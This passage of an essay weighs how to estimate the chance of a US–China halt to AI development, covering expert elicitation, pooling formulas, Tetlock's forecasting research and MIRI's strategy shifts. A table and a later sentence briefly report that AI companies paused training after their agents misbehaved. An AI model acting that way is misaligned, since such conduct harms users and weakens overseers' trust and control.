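1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible one and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people think about evidence on both sides before they settle on a number.
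2. The organisers show everyone the answers without names.
3. A facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons behind them. The experts share evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question, and nobody asks them to agree.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The organisers combine the second set mathematically.

The private rounds keep a former ambassador who speaks first from setting everyone else's estimate. Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef, in which 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 quantities that became known later. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individual members, and discussion improved both. But reef specialists see similar conditions every year, while diplomats have seen nothing nearly as similar to a halt.

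### Weighting experts by their record

The IDEA protocol can give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For a study of a halt, the organisers might ask how many on-site inspections American and Russian teams carried out under New START, or how many months a particular treaty took to enter into force after it was signed.

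For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, the true value should fall outside the range between her lowest and highest numbers about one time in ten. The chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss on five or more of ten seed questions is about one in 600. Cooke turns this kind of comparison into a calibration score. He also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can avoid misses by making her ranges very wide. Her weight is the product of the two scores, and it drops to zero if her calibration is too poor.

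Cooke and his colleague Abigail Colson reviewed 33 studies that used the method and found that about seven in ten of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In 26 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by performance predicted held-back seed questions better than weighting them equally. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier doubted that this advantage would survive such a test.

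The weights can change the answer a lot. Suppose three experts put the chance of a halt at 2%, 5% and 20%. If the third fails the seed questions and the first gets three times the weight of the second, the combined figure is 2.75%. If the first fails and the third gets three times the weight of the second, it is about 16%. Using these weights assumes that experts who judge their own uncertainty well on past inspections also judge the politics of 2035 well, which is plausible but can't be checked directly. Cooke's method also works best for quantities, so organisers might ask how many years it will take for a halt to happen and allow "never" as an answer.

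### A precedent from climate policy

More than 800 climate-policy specialists have already answered a political question of this kind. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) reports their judgments of how ambitious each country's pledge under the Paris Agreement was and how likely the country was to keep it. They generally considered the more ambitious pledges more credible, with Europe's at the top. They had less faith in the American pledge, and they treated the quality of a country's political institutions as a major reason to believe its pledge.

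That doubt about American promises matters for the last step towards a halt, in which the agreement survives for five years. The study also shows that researchers can get hundreds of specialists to judge whether governments will do what they say. But the respondents answered a survey, without the rounds of discussion and revision that IDEA requires. They also judged real pledges, with targets and dates. To ask about a halt, organisers would have to supply a text, and MIRI's draft agreement is detailed enough to use.

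Two existing exercises on AI each did part of what an expert survey should do. Gladstone reached experienced negotiators, but its published conclusion is about a treaty. The 2023 Metaculus workshop produced probabilities, but few people answered each question, and no question was about a halt. A better study could recruit people who have taken part in unofficial US–China dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019, and it helped prepare the Geneva meeting, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Anonymity would matter most to the Chinese participants.

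Recruiting the right people would not be enough, since the unaided experts Green and Armstrong tested barely beat chance. The study should therefore use Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method and ask each participant to estimate the probability of each step in the chain, as well as of the whole chain.

### Pooling the answers

If the same three experts have equal weights, the ordinary average of their probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20% is 9%. The *geometric mean of odds* is another way to combine them. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0645, or a probability of about 6%.

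The average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 2%, the average falls only to 8.3%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.1%. If the most hopeful expert says 60% instead of 20%, the average rises to 22% and the geometric mean to 10.5%. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.01% chance by introspection, so organisers who use the geometric mean should ask anyone who gives a tiny estimate to explain it.

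Averaging the experts' probabilities is the right choice if one expert understands the situation, the others don't, and nobody knows which one does. The disagreement about whether Beijing wants limits is somewhat like this. Averages also stay consistent when each expert splits the probability of a halt between a halt by treaty and a halt by other means. The averages of the two parts always add up to the average of the totals, while the geometric means of the parts generally don't add up to the geometric mean of the totals.

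The geometric mean suits experts who have each seen some of the evidence. It also gives the same result whether experts update on news before or after their estimates are combined. If an incident tripled every expert's odds, their probabilities would become about 6%, 14% and 43%, which average 21%. Averaging first and then tripling the odds would give 23%. The geometric mean gives 16% in either order. Jaime Sevilla, who helped develop the continuous version of Laplace's rule, recommends it as the default, and tests on resolved forecasting questions generally support him.

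If the experts' evidence is independent, the pooled figure should be further from 50% than the geometric mean of their odds, because several separate reasons for doubt are stronger than one. For example, raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 turns 6% into 1.6%. This adjustment would be a mistake for a panel of American diplomats who had all heard about the same meeting in Geneva, because their evidence would overlap. With so few experts, the choice of formula affects the result about as much as what the experts know, so a study should publish the individual answers and the pooled figure with and without this adjustment.

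### Scoring forecasts that won't resolve soon

An expert who gives a probability for 2035 has little to gain by thinking hard, because her forecast won't be scored for nine years. Karger and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers split the forecasters into two groups that don't communicate. Each group predicts the other's median forecast, and its members earn more for closer predictions. If a forecaster believes the other group is competent and trying hard, her best strategy is to work out what the evidence supports, because the other group will probably reach the same conclusion.

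In one experiment, the researchers asked questions whose answers would soon be known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than people who received a flat fee. In another experiment, two teams of superforecasters estimated how many lives various Covid policies would save, which nobody can observe directly, and reached similar figures.

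The method rewards agreement, which is a serious weakness when forecasting a halt, because two groups can agree on a conventional answer as easily as on a correct one. If everyone assumes the others will write 2%, then 2% is the safe answer. The method also penalizes forecasters for using private knowledge. A diplomat who knew that Washington and Beijing had secretly begun to discuss inspections would lose money by raising her estimate, since the other group would not know about the talks.

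The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. This gave AI specialists and superforecasters a reason to understand each other's views, but they still disagreed after months of discussion. The specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Organisers can reduce the problem by adding questions that are relevant to a halt and will resolve within a year or two. They could ask whether the two governments will notify each other of large training runs by the end of 2027, or whether any inspector will enter the other country's data centres by the end of 2028. If an expert did well on those questions, her forecasts for 2035 would deserve more weight. Diplomats with private information could also benefit from using it in their forecasts.

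## How accurate are forecasts of rare political events, and is a number worth giving?

An expert's record on questions that resolve within two years supports her forecast for 2035 only if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run most of the large tests of political forecasting. Forecasters in those tests showed real skill over months and, on certain subjects, some skill over decades, but the tests included almost no events as unlikely as a global halt.

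### Experts against simple rules

Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock asked 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and other specialists to forecast events around the world. For a typical question, they rated how likely a government was to lose ground, to hold steady and to gain at the next election. The project, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, collected 82,361 of these ratings. About 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" failed to happen, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner.

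Tetlock compared the experts with undergraduates, with simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue", and with a baseline that gives each of the three outcomes the same chance. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts did much better than the students, barely better than the baseline, and worse than the simple rules. They also did no better on their own subject than on other people's.

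Many readers of Tetlock's study concluded that expertise is worthless, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the average expert as only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock thinks reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the test favoured random guessing because Tetlock asked hard questions and allowed only three sensible answers, so a guesser could not lose points by choosing an absurd forecast, such as an economy growing by a million per cent.

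The rule that the recent past will continue has correctly predicted no halt every year so far. Until the year a halt happens, the rule will score better than any forecast that gives a halt some chance.

Thinking style did separate better forecasters from worse ones. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small ones "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. They also learned more from their mistakes, changing their beliefs after a surprising outcome by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Someone who explains all AI politics by great-power rivalry is a hedgehog, as is someone who is sure that the public will rise up after the first disaster.

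Foxes can overestimate probabilities when they consider many scenarios separately, which matters for the step-by-step estimates in the previous sections. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then asked about detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of ill feeling. The probabilities of the scenarios should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. When the experts had to scale their numbers back to a total of 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Listing many routes to a halt could produce a similarly large error. A forecaster can guard against it by also estimating the chance of no halt and checking that everything adds up to 100%.

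### A tournament for amateurs

Tetlock's next large test was a tournament that the research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. The agency hoped a team would beat the simple average of a crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that the Good Judgment Project, which he ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, passed the fourth-year target in the first year. The project's forecasters were volunteers, mostly without special knowledge.

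Each year the Good Judgment Project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, which would be nearly impossible by luck alone. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that an hour of training improved accuracy in all four years. Of the techniques taught, only the use of comparison classes, also called reference classes, was associated with significantly better forecasts.

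Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, calculated Brier scores (lower is better) for the project's forecasters. Untrained people who worked alone averaged 0.189, trained groups 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But hardly any question ran longer than a year, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded a halt within the next year. In 2019, Kokotajlo judged that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

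### Twenty-five years ahead

The best evidence on longer periods comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The table gives the Brier scores.

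| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | True base rate | "Nothing changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

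The generalists were well-educated people who specialised in other subjects. The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would have received by giving every country a probability equal to the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known in advance.

Specialists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than everyone else at both 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they were not simply overpredicting proliferation.

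When forecasting border changes, both groups beat the base rate, but the specialists had no advantage. Accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons. If the decline continued at that rate, after a little more than 50 years border forecasts would be no better than saying 50% every time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists know more about what it takes to build a bomb than anyone knows about what makes borders change. In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. He based that forecast on weapons programmes that others in his field were also watching.

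A halt is more like the border questions, because it depends on bargaining between governments and on who leads them. If that is right, experienced diplomats may forecast it no better than well-informed outsiders do. Averaging many people's forecasts would still help, since the averages were more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts on both subjects, with the largest advantage at 25 years. If Washington and Beijing began to negotiate over inspections, a halt would become more like a weapons programme, because specialists could follow its progress.

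The study has serious limits, most of which its authors list. The authors picked subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, the period was fairly calm, and the samples were small. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zeros. Because a forecaster who believed the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who believed it was 4%, the study can't show whether anybody can tell those chances apart 25 years ahead.

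### Surprises and things that never happened

Two political events that had seemed unlikely happened in 2016. On the day of the British referendum on leaving the European Union in June, betting odds implied less than a 25% chance that Leave would win. In November, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning the presidential election, and Wang, who had trusted the polls during the primaries, gave him 7% at most. FiveThirtyEight's forecast was hardly a failure, but Wang's was much worse.

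An older surprise more closely resembles a halt to AI development. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Many specialists saw the offer as propaganda that Moscow would never accept. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles and allowed each country to send inspectors to the other's territory.

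Predicted events that never happened are easier to forget. In July 2012 Citigroup's economists put the chance that Greece would leave the eurozone within 12 to 18 months at about 90%, but Greece is still a member. In autumn 2022 American intelligence reportedly put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine as high as 50% if its front collapsed. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson that November without using one. People have also been too hopeful. At his 2018 summit with Trump in Singapore, Kim Jong Un committed to work towards complete denuclearisation, but North Korea kept building weapons.

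Lists like this one can't measure how often forecasters go wrong, because anyone can add examples to either half. Most expert commentary can't either. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2023* (2023) named Iran becoming a nuclear state and Ukraine losing the war among the top risks and opportunities of 2023, and the next year's edition discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. None of the three happened in the year in question. A risk can be real and not come about, so without probabilities we can't tell whether the writers judged these risks well. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has looked into old long-range forecasts, notes that they are often so vague that they are difficult to assess.

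Outcomes that Tetlock's experts called nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. That rate is a poor guide to the chance of a halt, because his experts were choosing among three outcomes that had all looked possible to the person who wrote the question. Most things that people consider nearly impossible, such as a merger of France and Germany next year, would never have been on his list. The 15% is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a halt no chance at all, but it gives little reason to raise a carefully considered 2%.

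### Why nobody can check a 1% forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and the true chance of each is 5%. On average, about five will happen, rather than the one she expected. If the organisers distrust any forecaster who sees three or more such events happen, they will still miss her error 12% of the time, and they will wrongly distrust 8% of the forecasters whose 1% was exactly right. With only 20 questions, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of the events happens and her error goes undetected.

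A forecast of a halt can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose someone thinks that 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right estimate for 2035. If no halt happens, her confidence in the 1% estimate should rise only from 50% to 51%. If a halt does happen, she should put 83% on the 5% estimate, but by then the forecast would be of little use.

Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a ranking of forecasters can depend on one event. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave an average 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. They add that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk from 1997 to 2022 was 5%, and the world was lucky,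 or a billion times smaller.

The Brier score adds to the problem because it barely penalizes this kind of error. A person who says 1% when the truth is 5% does only about 3% worse on average than one who says 5%. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the *logarithmic score* for catastrophes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. If the event happens, the person who said 1% scores 4.6 and the person who said 5% scores 3.0. On average, the person who said 1% does about 20% worse. Someone who says 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

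Organisers could instead test people on other unlikely political events, such as whether each of 100 long-shot treaties will be signed within a year. This would measure a forecaster's skill at predicting rare political events rather than the accuracy of her forecast of a halt, but it is the only check available before 2035. The events would have to be unrelated. If all 100 treaties were about AI, one disaster might lead to ten of them being signed at once, and the test would be about as informative as one with only a few questions.

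### Does such an event have a probability at all?

A probability that nobody can check may be meaningless. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defend a version of this view in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They accept probabilities for dice, and for risks such as car accidents that recur under stable conditions. But they think most important decisions involve situations in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone put a number on each. One of their examples is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. Beforehand, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at anything from 40% to 95%. Obama concluded that the numbers disguised uncertainty, and Kay and King agree. They advise people to ask what is going on, build the best explanation they can, and choose plans that will still work if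 that explanation is wrong.

The objection is old. Friedman and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that probabilities without plentiful data had no real value, and John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of such matters in 1937, "We simply do not know." The objection also applies well to a halt. In 2016 nobody would have listed an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents among the events that might frighten governments, and the event that would lead to a halt may be just as hard to imagine today.

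Some of the writers discussed in Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reply on philosophical grounds that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it counts as one of a kind depends on the reference class. Friedman and colleagues offer the practical reply that if numbers in politics only give an illusion of detail, removing the detail should not make forecasts less accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 Good Judgment Project questions and rounded each one to the middle of a broad category. With two categories, anything below 50% became 25%. With seven, anything below about 14% became 7%. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

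| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

Rounding forecasts into a few broad categories reduced the superforecasters' accuracy most, because their scores were so good to begin with and because they had often been right to be nearly certain. Two categories correspond roughly to an intelligence report that says only "we judge" that something is true, and three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Training and practice helped people make useful distinctions on a finer scale, but education and numeracy did not. Diplomats who feel uncomfortable with numbers could therefore probably learn to use them.

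This evidence refutes the claim that political probabilities are always meaningless, but it doesn't extend to forecasts of a halt. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and every question had written rules. Kay and King could accept the result and say that it applies only to the part of politics that stays stable for two or three months. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, which doesn't come close to proving that she can tell 1% from 2%. Across the whole group, rounding forecasts below 14% to 7% made them worse on average but slightly better on the typical question, and under the logarithmic score it improved both. The evidence on small probabilities is therefore mixed, so ordinary people who say 1% may often be claiming to know more than they do.

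Declining to give a number also has drawbacks. In 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Amodei's word "infeasible" is just as open to misreading. Kay and King's advice to look for plans that survive being wrong is sound, but deciding how much to spend on guarding against each way of being wrong requires at least a rough sense of which is more likely. A range such as "1% to 10%" shows both the estimate and the doubt about it.

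### How exact does the number have to be?

A rough range is enough for some decisions. If developing inspection equipment costs $1 billion and having it ready when governments agree to a halt would be worth $500 billion, the work is worth funding as long as the chance of a halt is above 0.2%. The decision is therefore the same at 1% as at 5%. The difference would matter only if the equipment were worth between $20 billion and $100 billion.

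The choice between campaigning for a halt and working on alignment is harder because it depends on two uncertain numbers. Suppose someone puts the probability of a halt, *h*, between 1% and 20%, and the probability that researchers solve alignment in time without one, *a*, between 10% and 60%. The range for *h* covers most of the worked estimates in the earlier sections. The two ranges overlap between 10% and 20%, so either outcome could be more likely. By the formula given at the start, campaigning is the better use of effort if it raises *h* by more than (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*) times as much as the same effort would raise *a*.

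| *h* | *a* | Likelier | How much more the effort must raise *h* than *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | Alignment | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 40% | Alignment | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 15% | Neither | 1.0 times |
| 20% | 10% | Halt | 0.9 times |

The two probabilities switch order between the first row and the last, but the final column changes by less than a factor of three. Most of that change comes from *a*. If *a* stays at 40%, raising *h* from 1% to 5% lowers the break-even figure only from 1.65 to 1.58. The gap between 1% and 5%, which 100 test questions can barely detect, therefore has almost no effect here.

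The effect of campaigning is far less certain. If $10 million spent on it could raise *h* by anywhere from a thousandth to a tenth of a point, the range spans a factor of 100, and the effect of the same money on alignment may be just as unclear. A campaigner with a month for research would do better to study what past campaigns achieved per dollar than whether the chance of a halt is 3% or 6%.

Officials already reason this way in other fields. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, explained why Washington had hesitated to give Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious (Carnegie Endowment, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, 2025). His argument depended on the ten points that the decision might add, and would have been as strong if the chance had gone from 8%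 to 18%.

The size of the probability matters when an effort multiplies it, as many efforts towards a halt probably do. Suppose a halt depends on several steps, and better inspection technology raises the chance that verification works from 50% to 55%. That multiplies the probability of a halt by 1.1. If a halt had a 1% chance, the technology adds 0.1 percentage points, and if it had a 10% chance, a full point. The research is therefore worth about ten times as much to someone who believes the second figure. A forecaster who can say only that the chance is between 1% and 5% leaves a fivefold uncertainty about what the work is worth. That is a reason to narrow the range, but not to argue over whether the answer is 2% or 2.5%.

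## Do technical researchers misjudge politics?

Forecasters who want to narrow their range for the probability of a halt need to know which way their sources tend to err. Many of the people who first worried about advanced AI were computer scientists and mathematicians. Until about 2023, most of them seem to have considered a halt politically impossible and worked on alignment instead. Some of their colleagues think they misjudged the politics.

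### Grace's charge of a double standard

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes the fullest case against the pessimists. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published it three weeks after ChatGPT came out and three months before the open letter that asked for a pause. She writes that her colleagues had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, which outsiders found wildly ambitious. When that proved hard, they refused to consider persuading people not to build a dangerous one because they thought that was too ambitious. Her first guess is that slowing AI down is "probably" right, but she mainly wants people to think about the idea before they dismiss it.

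Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, predicted that regulation to slow AI research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like science, jobs and cures. Grace answers that societies often forgo valuable technology. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Small obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases suggest that profit and need drive technology less strongly than Byrnes assumed. They are weaker evidence about a halt, because a regulator can block a vaccine by withholding permission, whereas a halt means stopping rich companies in the middle of their work.

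Grace also thinks her colleagues picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because they know it is bad for them. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, spreading that information might achieve much of what a treaty would. Stigma and similar local laws in many countries could add to the effect. She suspects her colleagues habitually treat any regulation that misses one dangerous project as worthless. These are good arguments for slowing AI down, but a global halt has to be binding and verified, so her essay should raise a reader's estimate of the odds of a slowdown much more than of a halt.

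### Is it really an arms race?

The most common objection is that if the United States slows down, China will win. Grace replies with a small game in which two countries each decide whether to build. A country loses 1 unit by building, and if it builds alone it takes 10 units from the other. In this version, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either country builds, in which case each loses 10 units. The table shows the average result for one country.

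| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

Each country now does best by stopping if its rival stops and building if its rival builds. Let *d* be the chance of disaster. A country that builds alone gets 9 − 20*d* on average, so it should always build when *d* is below 45%. If its rival is building, it does better to build as long as *d* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, it is stable for both to stop and also for both to build.

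Grace says she made these numbers up. The least realistic seems to be the harm from disaster, which she sets equal to the harm from losing the race. If the harm from disaster is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a country can't avoid the disaster by stopping alone. A government that put the danger at 20% would then want to stop if it were more than 35% sure that its rival would stop too. Grace is right that the situation need not be an arms race, but for most estimates of the danger the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other to stop, and the pessimists said that trust was missing.

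She adds that people who reason this way always take the American side. If only fear of Beijing keeps Washington from slowing down, then Beijing could propose a mutual slowdown and get one. She wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and dealing with them felt much like dealing with Americans. However, scientists who answer a stranger's email are not representative of China's leaders.

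Yudkowsky's objection was partly technical. He argued that if the leading laboratories backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later, because chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving. Grace thinks a year is worth having, because alliances shift, public opinion can change as fast as it did in February 2020, and one year's delay may lead to another. She also argues that regulation and public distaste often delay things by much more than a year or two.

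### What the pessimists got wrong, and right

Grace's evidence that people can be persuaded was mostly anecdotal. She had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and had little trouble. The four years since then provide a better test, so the table compares what Byrnes, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten and Grace's other colleagues expected with events up to early December 2026.

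| Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only an intellectual elite can follow the argument | 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast |
| Advocates of slowing down will make enemies of AI researchers | About 1,000 employees of AI companies asked that governments be able to slow development |
| Only the most careful companies will respond to criticism | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, after their agents had misbehaved |
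| Regulation to slow research will fail | No federal law in the United States limits AI development |
| Coordinating with hostile countries is nearly impossible | The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits |

The pessimists predicted public opinion poorly. Their predictions about law and diplomacy have held up better, since nothing so far in either area has come close to a halt. Byrnes was also partly right about opponents. In 2025, investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict rules on AI.

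Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring "a decent slow-down", but admitted she had little evidence. By autumn 2026 several of them had publicly called for a slower pace, and this led to some delays of weeks or months.

### The advice not to brief Washington

According to the founders of Gladstone AI, some technical people were so sure politicians would react badly that they advised against talking to them at all. One of the founders, Jeremie Harris, told Shapira that around 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told him and his brother not to talk to the US government. The Open Philanthropy people feared that officials would hear that powerful AI was coming, ignore the danger and start a new Manhattan Project.

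The brothers took this advice for two weeks. Then, in what Harris calls a low-stakes test, they described the risk to officials who had no power to act on it. The officials found it far-fetched that AI would keep improving with scale, but agreed there would be reason to worry if it did. When the brothers then approached one agency after another, people often assumed some other agency was handling the problem.

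Harris gives only one side of a disagreement from six years ago. Open Philanthropy can't have objected to all contact with Washington, since in 2019 it had given $55 million to found a Georgetown University centre that advises policymakers on technology and security. The people who warned the brothers also foresaw a real problem, which is that an official can understand that AI is powerful and still want to build it faster. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. In September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". These episodes don't show that briefings backfire, because ChatGPT would have alerted officials to AI's importance anyway.

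Others who have briefed legislators also describe a friendlier reception than technical people had expected. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. MIRI (2025) wrote that month that its talks with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier. Members of Congress had told it that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had influenced their thinking. MIRI published this in an appeal for donations, which gave it a reason to report progress, and politicians rarely tell visitors that a meeting was useless. It acknowledged that it could not yet say how much of the interest would turn into action, and a year later no law has followed.

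### How MIRI changed its mind

MIRI has reversed its strategy more than once. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 it reported that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The next year MIRI began to seek an international agreement to halt AI development.

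In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy update (MIRI 2024). His colleagues had become less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of them had expected, and more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone there for their probability of doomsday. "We would not have predicted this level of interest," Bourgon wrote. This is unusually direct evidence that MIRI had been too pessimistic about politics, because it comes from MIRI itself.

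MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would succeed in time. It said its policy efforts also seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. By May 2024, MIRI (2024) was describing the effort to persuade governments worldwide to shut down frontier development as "the most viable path". It published no odds for a halt or for alignment, and its wording fits many pairs of numbers, such as 5% for a halt and 2% for alignment, or 1% and 0.1%.

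Which of the two numbers is higher is also a weak reason to change course, because the choice depends mostly on how far effort can raise each one. MIRI did have some evidence about that. Years of research had brought little progress by its own account, while a magazine article and a few interviews had drawn a response that surprised it.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She argued for more research and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. The three years end in January 2027, and she looks right about Congress. The companies slowed some of their work in 2026, but mainly because of what their agents had done.

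Some people who want slower AI still consider a halt unachievable. The online post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* proposes working on alignment while slowing progress as far as possible, and calls a shutdown "not really an option".

### One page

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the opposite mistake. On 12 September 2026 he told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi should share the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said. "This is like a one-page document." *The Economist* responded that month with an article that *Hindustan Times* published as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

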